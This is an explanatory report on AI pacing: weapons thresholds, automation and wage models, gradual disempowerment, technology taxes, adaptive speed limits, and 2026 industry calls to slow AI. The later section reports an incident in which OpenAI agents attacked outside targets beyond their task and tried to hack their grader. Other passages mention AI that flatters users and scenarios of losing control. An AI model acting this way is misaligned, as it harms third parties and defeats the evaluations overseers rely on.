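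Models may also be poor judges of which safety research is worth doing. Anthropic reports that Claude still lags well behind skilled people at choosing goals, in both research and engineering. The evidence is more encouraging for smaller decisions. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models to suggest the next step instead. Another copy of Claude preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64 percent of the time. But at moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The choice of a next step in an experiment is also easier to check afterward than the choice of which danger to study.

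AI may therefore speed up fixing known failures more than finding new ones. How much this matters depends on how many serious failures are still unknown, which nobody can count. Companies could at least measure whether AI speeds up their safety teams as much as their other teams, and how often AI's errors get past human reviewers. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking both and say little such data exists. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

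## Which harms would remain if AI arrived slowly?

Some of the worst harms people fear from AI would remain if it arrived slowly. An AI system that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous whether developers took five years or thirty to build it. If machines eventually do every task, wages may collapse even if the change is slow. Slow change could even worsen one harm, the loss of people's influence over governments and the economy, because it might happen so gradually that nobody tries to stop it.

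### Help with making weapons

Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed only the lower threshold. Both thresholds are defined by capability, so the same model would get the same result if the company had built it ten years later.

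Models may soon cross the higher threshold, CB-2. In June Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's tests of its November model. Of 16 people working on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model had not crossed CB-2.

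A slower arrival would give governments more time to prepare. Suppose defenses such as faster vaccine production take ten years to build. Suppose also that once AI can help with a weapon, the chance of a major attack is 1 percent a year without the defenses and 0.2 percent with them. The table shows the total chance of an attack over the first 50 years after AI reaches that level.

| AI reaches the dangerous level in | Work on defenses starts in | Expected attacks over the next 50 years |
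|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | Year 0 | 0.16 |
| Year 12 | Year 0 | 0.10 |
| Year 2 | Year 2 | 0.18 |
| Year 12 | Year 12 | 0.18 |

If work starts in year 0, slow arrival prevents about 0.06 attacks. The other 0.10 come from the level of capability, so no slowdown would prevent them. If nobody starts work until the danger has arrived, slow arrival postpones the risk but doesn't reduce it.

Developers did some of this work early. OpenAI first published its framework for dangerous capabilities in December 2023, well before models approached their 2026 capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a newer precaution. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organizations have to apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

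Steady progress can also make it hard to say when a model has become too dangerous. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's November decision, but he writes that "the frog continues to boil" and doubts that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. He wants the company to say what score would have counted as passing. An outside *review of the cb risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 calls for new tests and independent assessments. Slower progress would leave more time to develop these, but someone would still have to decide how much danger is too much.

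### When machines can do every task

Whether workers lose income permanently may depend on how much of their work machines can eventually do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a future that may end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do every task people can.

They divide work into small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. The tasks complement one another, so when machines do their share cheaply, the tasks left to people become more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into fewer and fewer tasks. Labor stays scarce, and wages stay above the return on capital, only while

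K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital (K), such as machines and computers, per unit of labor (L), and with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks (the share Φ, or phi). If capital never grew, labor would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. Some people would then be doing work that machines could do equally well, and a worker would earn no more than a unit of capital. With the paper's numbers, that is a little over a third of the starting wage.

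Capital does grow, because automation makes investment more profitable. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | Rise roughly in line with output, by about 2 percent a year |
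| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

The two AGI scenarios differ in speed, but wages end at the same low level in both. Korinek and Suh prove that wages end there under full automation no matter how much people save. Workers on the slower path get more years of good wages first, which could matter a great deal to someone close to retirement, but their children face the same labor market as they would on the faster path.

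The bout of automation scenario is different because some tasks always remain for people. If machines had taken over the same tasks more slowly, investment could have kept up, so the speed of automation causes the temporary collapse in wages. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the scenarios, also warns that wages may fall if automation is too quick, "even if full automation is never reached".

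Korinek and Suh also work out how fast is too fast when machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With the values in their simulations, their formulas give these results:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 14% | 8% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

All these paths lead toward the same end, with fewer and fewer tasks left to people, so the differences between them come from speed. Faster automation is better for workers up to a rate of 9 percent, beyond which investment can't keep up. The exact limits mean little, because they depend on how productive capital is in a fully automated economy. In the simulations, each unit of capital in such an economy produces half its value every year. If it produced 30 percent instead, wages would grow fastest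 at an automation rate of 4 percent and collapse above 8 percent.

The model probably understates the harm of speed, since its workers move to new tasks instantly and never wait for retraining. It also treats the whole population as one household that owns all the capital. That household gets richer even when wages collapse, because output grows by 18 percent a year. In a real economy, the harm would fall on people who live on their wages and own little.

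One extension of the model makes size matter even more, and another makes it matter much less. In the first, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. In the second, AI also automates research, and productivity can rise so quickly that wages recover after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but don't combine them in one model.

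They also consider a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, this government would let automation run freely for 14 years and then hold it to the best constant rate. Wages would keep growing, but the country would eventually give up nearly all the output it could have had. This policy permanently leaves some work to people, so it limits the size of the change as well as its speed.

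A government could instead accept the technology and tax it for as long as it widens inequality. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2019) studies a government that can tax incomes and the firms that use a new technology but can't compensate each loser exactly. If robots widen the gap between high and low pre-tax wages, a tax on robots narrows it slightly. This tax still has a purpose after everyone has adjusted, unlike a temporary tax meant to ease the transition.

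The tax is small, though. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* puts the best rate between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Costinot and Werning find that the rate may fall as automation deepens, even while inequality grows. They also conclude that technological progress is always welcome, so their argument for a lasting tax doesn't support slowing progress down. The estimates are for robots under current American income taxes, and the best rates could be very different for a technology that replaced most human work.

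*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments must pass taxes on AI early, because once most of their revenue comes from AI they will have little reason to look after citizens. It compares such governments to states that live off oil. The comparison is weaker than the paper suggests, because the paper says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. The Saudi and Omani governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little say in how the country is run. An economy run by AI could likewise leave people financially comfortable but with little political power.

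### Losing influence a little at a time

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed this worry in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment". They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them. If AI does the work, a firm can prosper without employees and a state can raise money without taxing wages. Officials may come to rely on AI to write and carry out laws, and AI may produce more of what people read and watch. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, since people without economic power have less influence over politicians. All of this could happen without an AI system seizing power or a sudden jump in capabilities.

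*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Such people could still be numerous and prosperous. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, suggests an early stage in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. Competition could spread the teams' work even if it reflects human values less well.

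Slow change helps if it gives people time to respond, but it may also keep them from noticing that they need to. Suppose workers' share of national income would fall steadily from 60 to 10 percent if nobody acted, and that people need two years to stop the fall once they start to act. The table shows where the share would end up.

| What makes people act | Fall spread over 5 years | Fall spread over 30 years |
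|---|---|---|
| The share drops by more than 2 points in a year | Stops at 30% | Reaches 10% |
| The share drops below 40% | Stops at 20% | Stops at 37% |

On the slow path, the share never drops by as much as 2 points in a year, so people who react only to sudden losses never act. People who react to how much they have lost in total do much better on the slow path, because they lose less while they organize.

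Critics expect people to react in time. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it unfolds, and that people could use powerful AI to help solve it. The essay also doubts that everyone would lose power. Even without wages, some people would earn income from capital they owned, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. Leaders with honest AI advisers would see the danger coming, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. The author therefore expects the trouble to come from a small group of people holding most of the power or from AI with the wrong aims, and guesses that each is about ten times as likely as all of humanity losing power to well-behaved AI.

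A reply titled *Also very rough response* says that this depends on what "well-behaved" means. If AI merely does what its developer wants and approves of, human influence could still erode without anyone ending up in charge. Whether anyone ends up in charge matters less for most people, because they lose their influence either way.

The critical essay also describes how the reaction might fail. People who dislike what AI is doing to society tend to start fewer AI companies and use less AI, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Others prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. By the time the loss is obvious, those who would have resisted may be too weak to reverse it, in which case more time would make things worse.

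Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories like this include the forces that speed up the loss but omit those that oppose it, such as political movements and open conflict. He thinks people may react to the expectation of very powerful AI before it exists. New York's school ban gives his view some support, since it followed an intense backlash long before anyone had good evidence about what AI does to learning. But parents could pressure the city because they still had influence over it. It is harder to know whether people would resist as effectively after losing much of that influence.

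### Sorting the harms

Slowing AI down enough would remove harms caused only by the speed of change, reduce harms caused by both speed and size, and leave harms caused only by size unchanged. Size includes how capable AI finally becomes.

| Source of the harm | Example | Observation that would change the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | Research on AI in schools is out of date when it appears | Schools still can't teach well with an AI tool that has stayed the same for ten years, which would point to size or the kind of change |
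| Size alone | Wages collapse because machines can do every task | Wages recover as investment catches up, without a burst of new technology, which would point to speed |
| Both together | AI helps people make biological weapons | Defenses eventually remove nearly all the extra risk, which would leave only speed, or a long head start makes no difference, which would leave only size |

Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify because a slower path could either reduce or increase the loss of human influence. Researchers could study past cases where groups of citizens lost political influence and compare how strongly they resisted sudden and gradual losses of the same size. If citizens mostly resisted the sudden losses, slowing AI down would do little to protect human influence unless someone also tracked how much people had already lost.

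## When is it worth slowing a technology down?

Slowing a technology down is worth it when the harm that extra time prevents is greater than the benefits people give up by waiting. Even then, a government may not need to act. If the people who choose the pace also bear the losses from the disruption, they already have a reason to go more slowly.

The economist Michael Mussa applied this argument to trade in *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization* (1984). Moving workers and equipment out of a protected industry costs more when it's done quickly, but that alone doesn't justify cutting tariffs slowly, because owners and workers who bear the costs will spread out the moves themselves.

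Suppose a company has to move 1,000 workers into jobs where each will produce 10 percent more. Moving them faster costs more, as in the convex case described earlier, but every year of waiting gives up some of the extra output. The table gives both costs in worker-years of pay.

| Time taken | Cost of moving | Output lost by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 10 years | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
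| 20 years | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |

A company that bears both losses will choose ten years, which is also best for everyone together. If it bears only a quarter of the loss from moving and its workers bear the rest, its own loss is smallest at five years. The total loss is then 250 worker-years higher than at ten years.

Anyone arguing for intervention therefore has to explain why the people who set the pace don't bear all the harm it causes. Workers may have no insurance against losing their trade, or no way to borrow while they look for another. They may hold up others in a queue, as in Levy Yeyati's model. Or nobody may know yet how dangerous the technology is.

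### Taxing a technology while workers move

Lehr and Restrepo (2024) start from the missing insurance in *Optimal Gradualism*, where gradualism means a policy of spreading a change out over time. Their model divides the economy into "islands", each representing a kind of job. A new technology can do the work on some islands, and it gets cheaper over time. Workers there can't earn more than it costs, so their wages fall with its price. They gradually leave for islands where pay is rising. Everyone gains in the long run, but people who leave late spend years on falling pay.

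A tax on the technology helps these workers because it makes the machine more expensive, which raises the wage they can earn. In simplified notation, the best tax at any moment is

τ = Σ (W/m) × (v − 1) × e

The sum covers every group of workers. W is the group's total pay, m is what firms spend on the technology, and v is how much an extra dollar is worth to the group compared with the average person. The last term, e, is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1 percent.

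For example, suppose disrupted workers together earn twice what firms spend on the technology. If a dollar is worth 20 percent more to these workers than to the average person, and each 1 percent rise in the technology's use lowers their wages by 0.2 percent, the effect on them adds 8 percentage points to the best tax rate on the technology. If half of them leave and nothing else changes, it adds only 4 points. Once they have all left, the tax has no purpose and should be zero.

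Lehr and Restrepo apply the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States, the China shock and Colombia's 1990 tariff cuts. In the table, welfare means the permanent percentage change in consumption that would be as good or bad for workers as the disruption. The ranges depend mainly on whether workers can save, borrow or share risks.

| | Routine jobs, from 1986 | Chinese imports, from 1991 | Colombia, from 1990 |
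|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who leave disrupted jobs each year | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Best tax or tariff early on | 7.5–10% | 5–10% | 6–14% |
| Rate after the fastest phase-out | 1% by 2020 | 1–2% by 2005 | 1% by 2020 |
| Disrupted workers' welfare loss without the policy | 1–3% | 9.5–12% | 10–12% |
| Their improvement with the policy | 2–4 points | 1–3 points | 1–2 points |
| Cost to other workers | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points | 0.1–0.2 points |

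Taxing automation could have turned a loss into a gain for many workers in routine jobs. The import tax would have left exposed workers far worse off than before, although it would have done almost no harm to everyone else.

If workers can save, the best policy delays all automation of routine jobs for about five years. The delay gives workers time to build up savings and start moving to other jobs before their pay falls. But a tax on automation that supports pay in old jobs also gives people less reason to leave them. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the best tax falls faster. In some versions it becomes a subsidy for automation by 2020, which rewards workers who have already moved.

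Colombia cut its average effective tariffs by about 45 percentage points in two years. According to the model, the country should have made a large cut at once and phased out the rest over decades. The actual speed would have been right if 20 percent of workers had left the disrupted jobs each year. At that rate, 86 percent would have left within ten years, compared with 26 percent at the estimated rate.

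The Colombian government had planned a gradual reform. It sped the reform up partly because it feared that political opposition would stop a slow one, and that firms wouldn't restructure if they doubted the reform would last. The model leaves these risks out. A reform that stops halfway doesn't reach the same end state, so a government may reasonably accept some harm from speed to make sure it finishes the reform.

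All three results depend on how slowly workers leave, which Lehr and Restrepo infer from pay rather than from counts of people changing jobs. Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16 percent slower pay growth by 2007 than similar workers. That is about 70 percent of the fall in relative pay in those occupations, which suggests that most of these workers stayed. But the model assumes that anyone who leaves earns full pay elsewhere. If people lose pay by changing occupations, some workers with low earnings may have left, and a tax that supports wages in their old jobs would help them less.

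### Why slower progress is not the same as a tax

Lehr and Restrepo find that a temporary tax on using the technology raises welfare, but that slowing the technology's improvement brings no gain. In their simulations, 50 percent slower progress reduces welfare by 0.42 percent for routine jobs and 0.05 percent for Chinese imports, even with no tax in place.

Suppose a machine does a job for $80. A 5 percent tax raises its price to $84, so workers who do the same job can earn $84 too. If firms then use 95 machines instead of 100, the government collects $380, which it can give back to the public. The only real loss is about $10, from the five jobs where the machine was slightly cheaper than the alternative.

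Now suppose there is no tax, but slower progress leaves the machine costing $84 to run. The workers gain just as much, but the extra $380 pays for electricity, parts and other real resources, so nobody gets it back.

Slower progress could in principle raise welfare if the government didn't tax the technology. This is more likely if disrupted workers suffer badly and take a long time to move to other work, and if the technology improves quickly from the start. But if the government already has the best taxes in place, faster progress is always better in the model, because the government can use taxes to get the same effect as slower progress.

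The result supports slowing AI adoption to help displaced workers, but not slowing progress in AI capabilities. It assumes the technology is harmless apart from its effect on pay, so it doesn't cover cyberattacks or losing control of AI systems. Lehr and Restrepo also leave congestion out of their estimates, although they consider it an important reason for gradualism. AI would also be harder to tax than the machine in the example, because the same chatbot can replace one worker and make another more productive.

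### Workers who cannot borrow

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the government taxes technology because it cares about who gains and who loses. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that a government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about equality.

They argue that firms automate too much too early. A displaced worker's income is lowest in the first years, before the worker finds a new occupation. Borrowing would spread the loss over many years, but banks rarely lend to people without jobs. Such a worker might give up $130 in five years for $100 today. A firm deciding whether to automate compares money now with money in five years at the ordinary interest rate and ignores how badly the worker needs money now. In theory, a tax on automation combined with labor market programs could make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else.

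The best tax in their simulations starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to nearly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to reach its halfway point instead of 16. Welfare rises by 0.80 percent for workers whose occupations are automated, and falls by 0.19 percent for other workers and 0.08 percent for new generations. The overall gain is 0.20 percent.

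That gain is small, and the estimate has changed a lot. In their 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4 percent, twenty times the current figure. The tax rates look more reliable because they are close to Lehr and Restrepo's, but both studies use models fitted to the same research on American routine workers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?*, by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, also supports a temporary tax. As Lehr and Restrepo summarize it, the best tax on robots is positive during the transition and falls to zero once the affected generations retire. The tax could therefore last several decades, because someone who loses a trade at 30 may work for another 35 years.

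### Why not just pay the workers?

If a government could identify every worker a technology had displaced and pay them directly, it would have no reason to tax the technology. The economy would get the full benefit of the machines, and the workers would share in it. Lehr and Restrepo accept this but doubt that governments can identify the displaced workers.

In the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to trade, for example, officials have to decide case by case whether imports caused a layoff, which is slow and subjective. Payments from the program rose by less than one cent for every dollar that workers lost to trade disruptions. A similar program for workers displaced by AI might be harder to run, because it is often unclear whether AI caused a layoff or an unfilled vacancy.

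A broader program, such as more generous unemployment insurance, avoids this problem but also pays people whom the technology didn't affect and may lead some of them to work less. When Lehr and Restrepo let the government use both tools, it raises the marginal income tax rate by only about one percentage point and barely changes the tax on technology. They explain that the disrupted group is too small to justify a program for everyone. This explanation fits the China shock, which disrupted 1.6 percent of workers in their model, better than it fits routine jobs, where the figure is about 28 percent.

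Existing help weakens the case for taxing technology. When Lehr and Restrepo include the protection that American taxes and benefits already provide, the best technology taxes are smaller and end sooner.

Beraja and Zorzi calculate that, to match the benefit of their tax, wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker. That would cost far more than the United States spends on workers displaced by trade. But the workers receive that money, so the cost to society is only the administration and whatever harm the extra taxes do, which could be much less than $20,000 per worker.

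### When time reveals the danger

Another reason to go slowly is that nobody knows how harmful a technology will be. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, each sector of the economy that uses it may be unable to switch back.

In the example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20 percent. If it is dangerous, the danger takes 20 years on average to appear, so each year in which none appears makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Society adopts the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. The table applies the formula to two technologies, one that improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old technology and one that improves 1.8 points faster.

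| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors using the slower-improving technology | Sectors using the faster-improving technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that, after the first couple of decades, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, so the possible losses also grow faster. And when the technology promises enormous benefits in the distant future, a few years' delay hardly reduces their total value. If the damage would be small compared with the benefits, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

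The long wait also depends on how productive the new technology is at the start. In the example, it begins no more productive than the old one, and the slower-improving version is only 6 percent better after ten years, so early delay gives up almost no benefit. If it started out 35 percent better, about 45 percent of sectors would be using it by year 20 under the same formula, instead of 3 percent.

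In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on AI would delay adoption but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could instead temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm and let the others use it freely. This would give up fewer benefits than slowing every use equally.

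### When use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. That makes waiting look very attractive. But some harms appear only with use. If an AI tutor seriously misleads one student in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 students has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such case, while a trial with 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. If the harm takes five years to appear, though, adding students won't reveal it sooner.

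*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, allows for both ways of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it may know more about the risks than the regulator does. The firm also has more reason to take risks than society does, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. For example, a city might allow 1,000 self-driving taxis this year and plan to allow 5,000 next year, but lower that number if there are too many accidents. The firm can operate freely below the cap without paying a tax.

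Their first theorem assumes that the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly how much the firm likes to gamble. It shows that no rule the regulator could use, including a tax, guarantees society a better worst-case result than the speed limit. The regulator sets the limit at the speed it would choose if it ran the firm with only its own information. A firm that chooses to go slower must have a reason, such as private bad news, and if even a firm that likes to gamble thinks it should slow down, society should want it to.

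In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology can take only a finite number of sizes, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the start, but at some point the regulator would do better by changing them. A firm that expects this could adjust its behavior to influence the next rule.

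Both results rely on the assumption that nobody can scale the technology back down. Holding back now is valuable because a firm that expands too far can't undo it. If the firm could easily retreat after discovering a problem, there would be much less reason for a speed limit. The assumption fits an AI model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. It fits a model on the developer's own computers less well, although withdrawing even that model can be hard once hospitals or schools depend on it.

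The theorems don't show that the right limit is strict. If the regulator learns a lot from use and expects little harm, the best limit could be so loose that it hardly affects the firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature, because the more powerful systems built since have not done significant harm and have taught people a great deal.

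Another option is to make firms pay for harm after it happens. The economist Joshua Gans finds that legal liability often works better than restrictions in advance. Liability lets useful products reach people sooner and still gives firms a reason to be careful. It is a weak deterrent when the possible damage exceeds the firm's assets, or when there may be nobody left to sue.

### What delay costs

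Delay is expensive even when nothing goes wrong. If a technology spreads evenly over thirty years instead of five, its uses begin 12.5 years later on average. If the technology eventually raises national output by 4 percent a year, that delay loses half a year's output. Stretching five years to ten costs only a tenth of a year's output, so a short delay may be worthwhile even if a long one isn't. Levy Yeyati uses break-even gains to weigh benefits like these against the losses of displaced workers.

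Delaying a technology can cause harm as permanent as the harm from introducing it quickly. For example, a patient who dies the year before a new drug arrives cannot benefit from it. Arguments for waiting because a new technology's harms are irreversible should therefore also consider the irreversible harms of waiting.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing down can increase the danger, because standing still isn't safe if people already have technologies that could destroy civilization. Suppose the risk is 1 percent a year until better technology removes it. If that takes 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe is nearly 40 percent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 25 years, and the chance falls to 22 percent. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts it, people "experience fewer years of risk overall".

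Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise as an economy grows and then fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high", though progress could still be too fast.

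The argument fails if faster progress raises the yearly risk by more than it shortens the dangerous period. In the example, doubling the speed stops helping once it pushes the risk above about 2 percent a year. Greater wealth also may not lead to greater safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and the risk of human extinction from AI, notes that a lack of coordination could prevent people from making the necessary effort. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model ties risk to how much people consume, while the worst risks plausibly come from new technology, so growing richer might do little to reduce them.

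Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for faster growth is about speeding up all technology equally, including vaccines and other defenses, so it also doesn't settle whether to slow AI alone. If governments slowed only the development of more capable AI while safety research and medicine continued at full speed, the defenses would have more time to get ahead. Much of that advantage would disappear if the slowdown delayed the defenses too.

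*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger in AI development. The first is having a dangerous model in the world, which adds risk every month. The second is building a more capable model, which adds risk with each advance, however long it takes. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless researchers use the time to make AI safer.

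Suppose the first danger is 1 percent a year, and the advances bring a total risk of about 10 percent.

| Path to the same level of AI | Chance of a catastrophe on the way |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% |
| 20 years, with no progress in safety | 26% |
| 20 years, with safety research that halves both dangers | 14% |

With these numbers, the slow path is safer only if extra safety research reduces the danger by more than a third, and waiting without doing that research makes things worse.

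In Gan's own, much more alarming scenario, people have a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during an 18-month period of rapid progress at full speed. The chance falls to 8 percent if a developer first devotes all its computing power to safety, then follows the same path while still spending whatever it can spare on safety. Under that plan, customers lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years. If safety research is more productive, a developer can stay within the same limits on risk and delay with a safety head start of only 7.5 months, and customers lose about 4 percent of the five-year value.

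The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, either. If it removes very little, even a long delay would leave most of the danger.

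## Who wants AI paced, and how would it be done?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted AI to improve more slowly. They called this pacing, which means slowing progress or deployment without stopping it. By early December Anthropic had imposed a few short delays on itself, and six American companies had signed a safety accord with the White House, but the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone can develop or deploy AI.

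### From "untenable" to a three-step plan

In January, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He reasoned that if one company held back, others would build the same systems almost as quickly, and that if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. By June he wanted binding regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for rigorous testing of the most advanced models, and for the power to block or reverse the release of any that failed. Such a rule wouldn't slow a company whose models pass.

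On July 28 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) notes that the technology and rules were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, so someone could sign without wanting one yet.

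Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But most employees didn't sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The list is good evidence that many senior researchers were worried, but we can infer little from it about everyone else's views.

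On September 12 Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the system that graded their work.

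Only the acceleration is purely a matter of speed. A swarm that attacks strangers would be dangerous even if a company had built it slowly. Amodei connects the incident to speed by estimating that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, which leaves little time to learn how to prevent it.

Amodei also said he had seen no point in slowing down in 2023, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. Now they can study these failures in real systems, and he thinks an extra year or two of such work would greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on companies using the time well. In Gan's model of AI risk, described in the previous section, delay without extra safety research makes a catastrophe more likely.

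*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI developers, including Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Some people who favor rapid progress agreed. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up his position as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A more careful pace might reach the same capabilities sooner, for instance by avoiding an accident that could lead to a harsh crackdown.

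Others objected, including Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

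### What Amodei promises and what he asks of others

The September plan had three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The other two steps were appeals, partly because competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

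In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law on November 30 for companies at or near the frontier and announced several more voluntary steps. Parekh (2026) summarizes both in *AI*. The table lists the promises beside the requests.

| Subject | What Anthropic is doing | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Access like an employee's at every frontier company |
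| Using a new model to improve the next one | Waits 14 days | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
| Training | Has delayed its next large training run from November to at least January | No training past certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety |
| Release | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Mandatory testing, and government power to block a model |
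| Staff | Is moving over 100 technical employees to safety and security, after dozens who moved earlier | Nothing specific |

Anthropic calls its steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so employees can use the new model for safety and security work from the first day.

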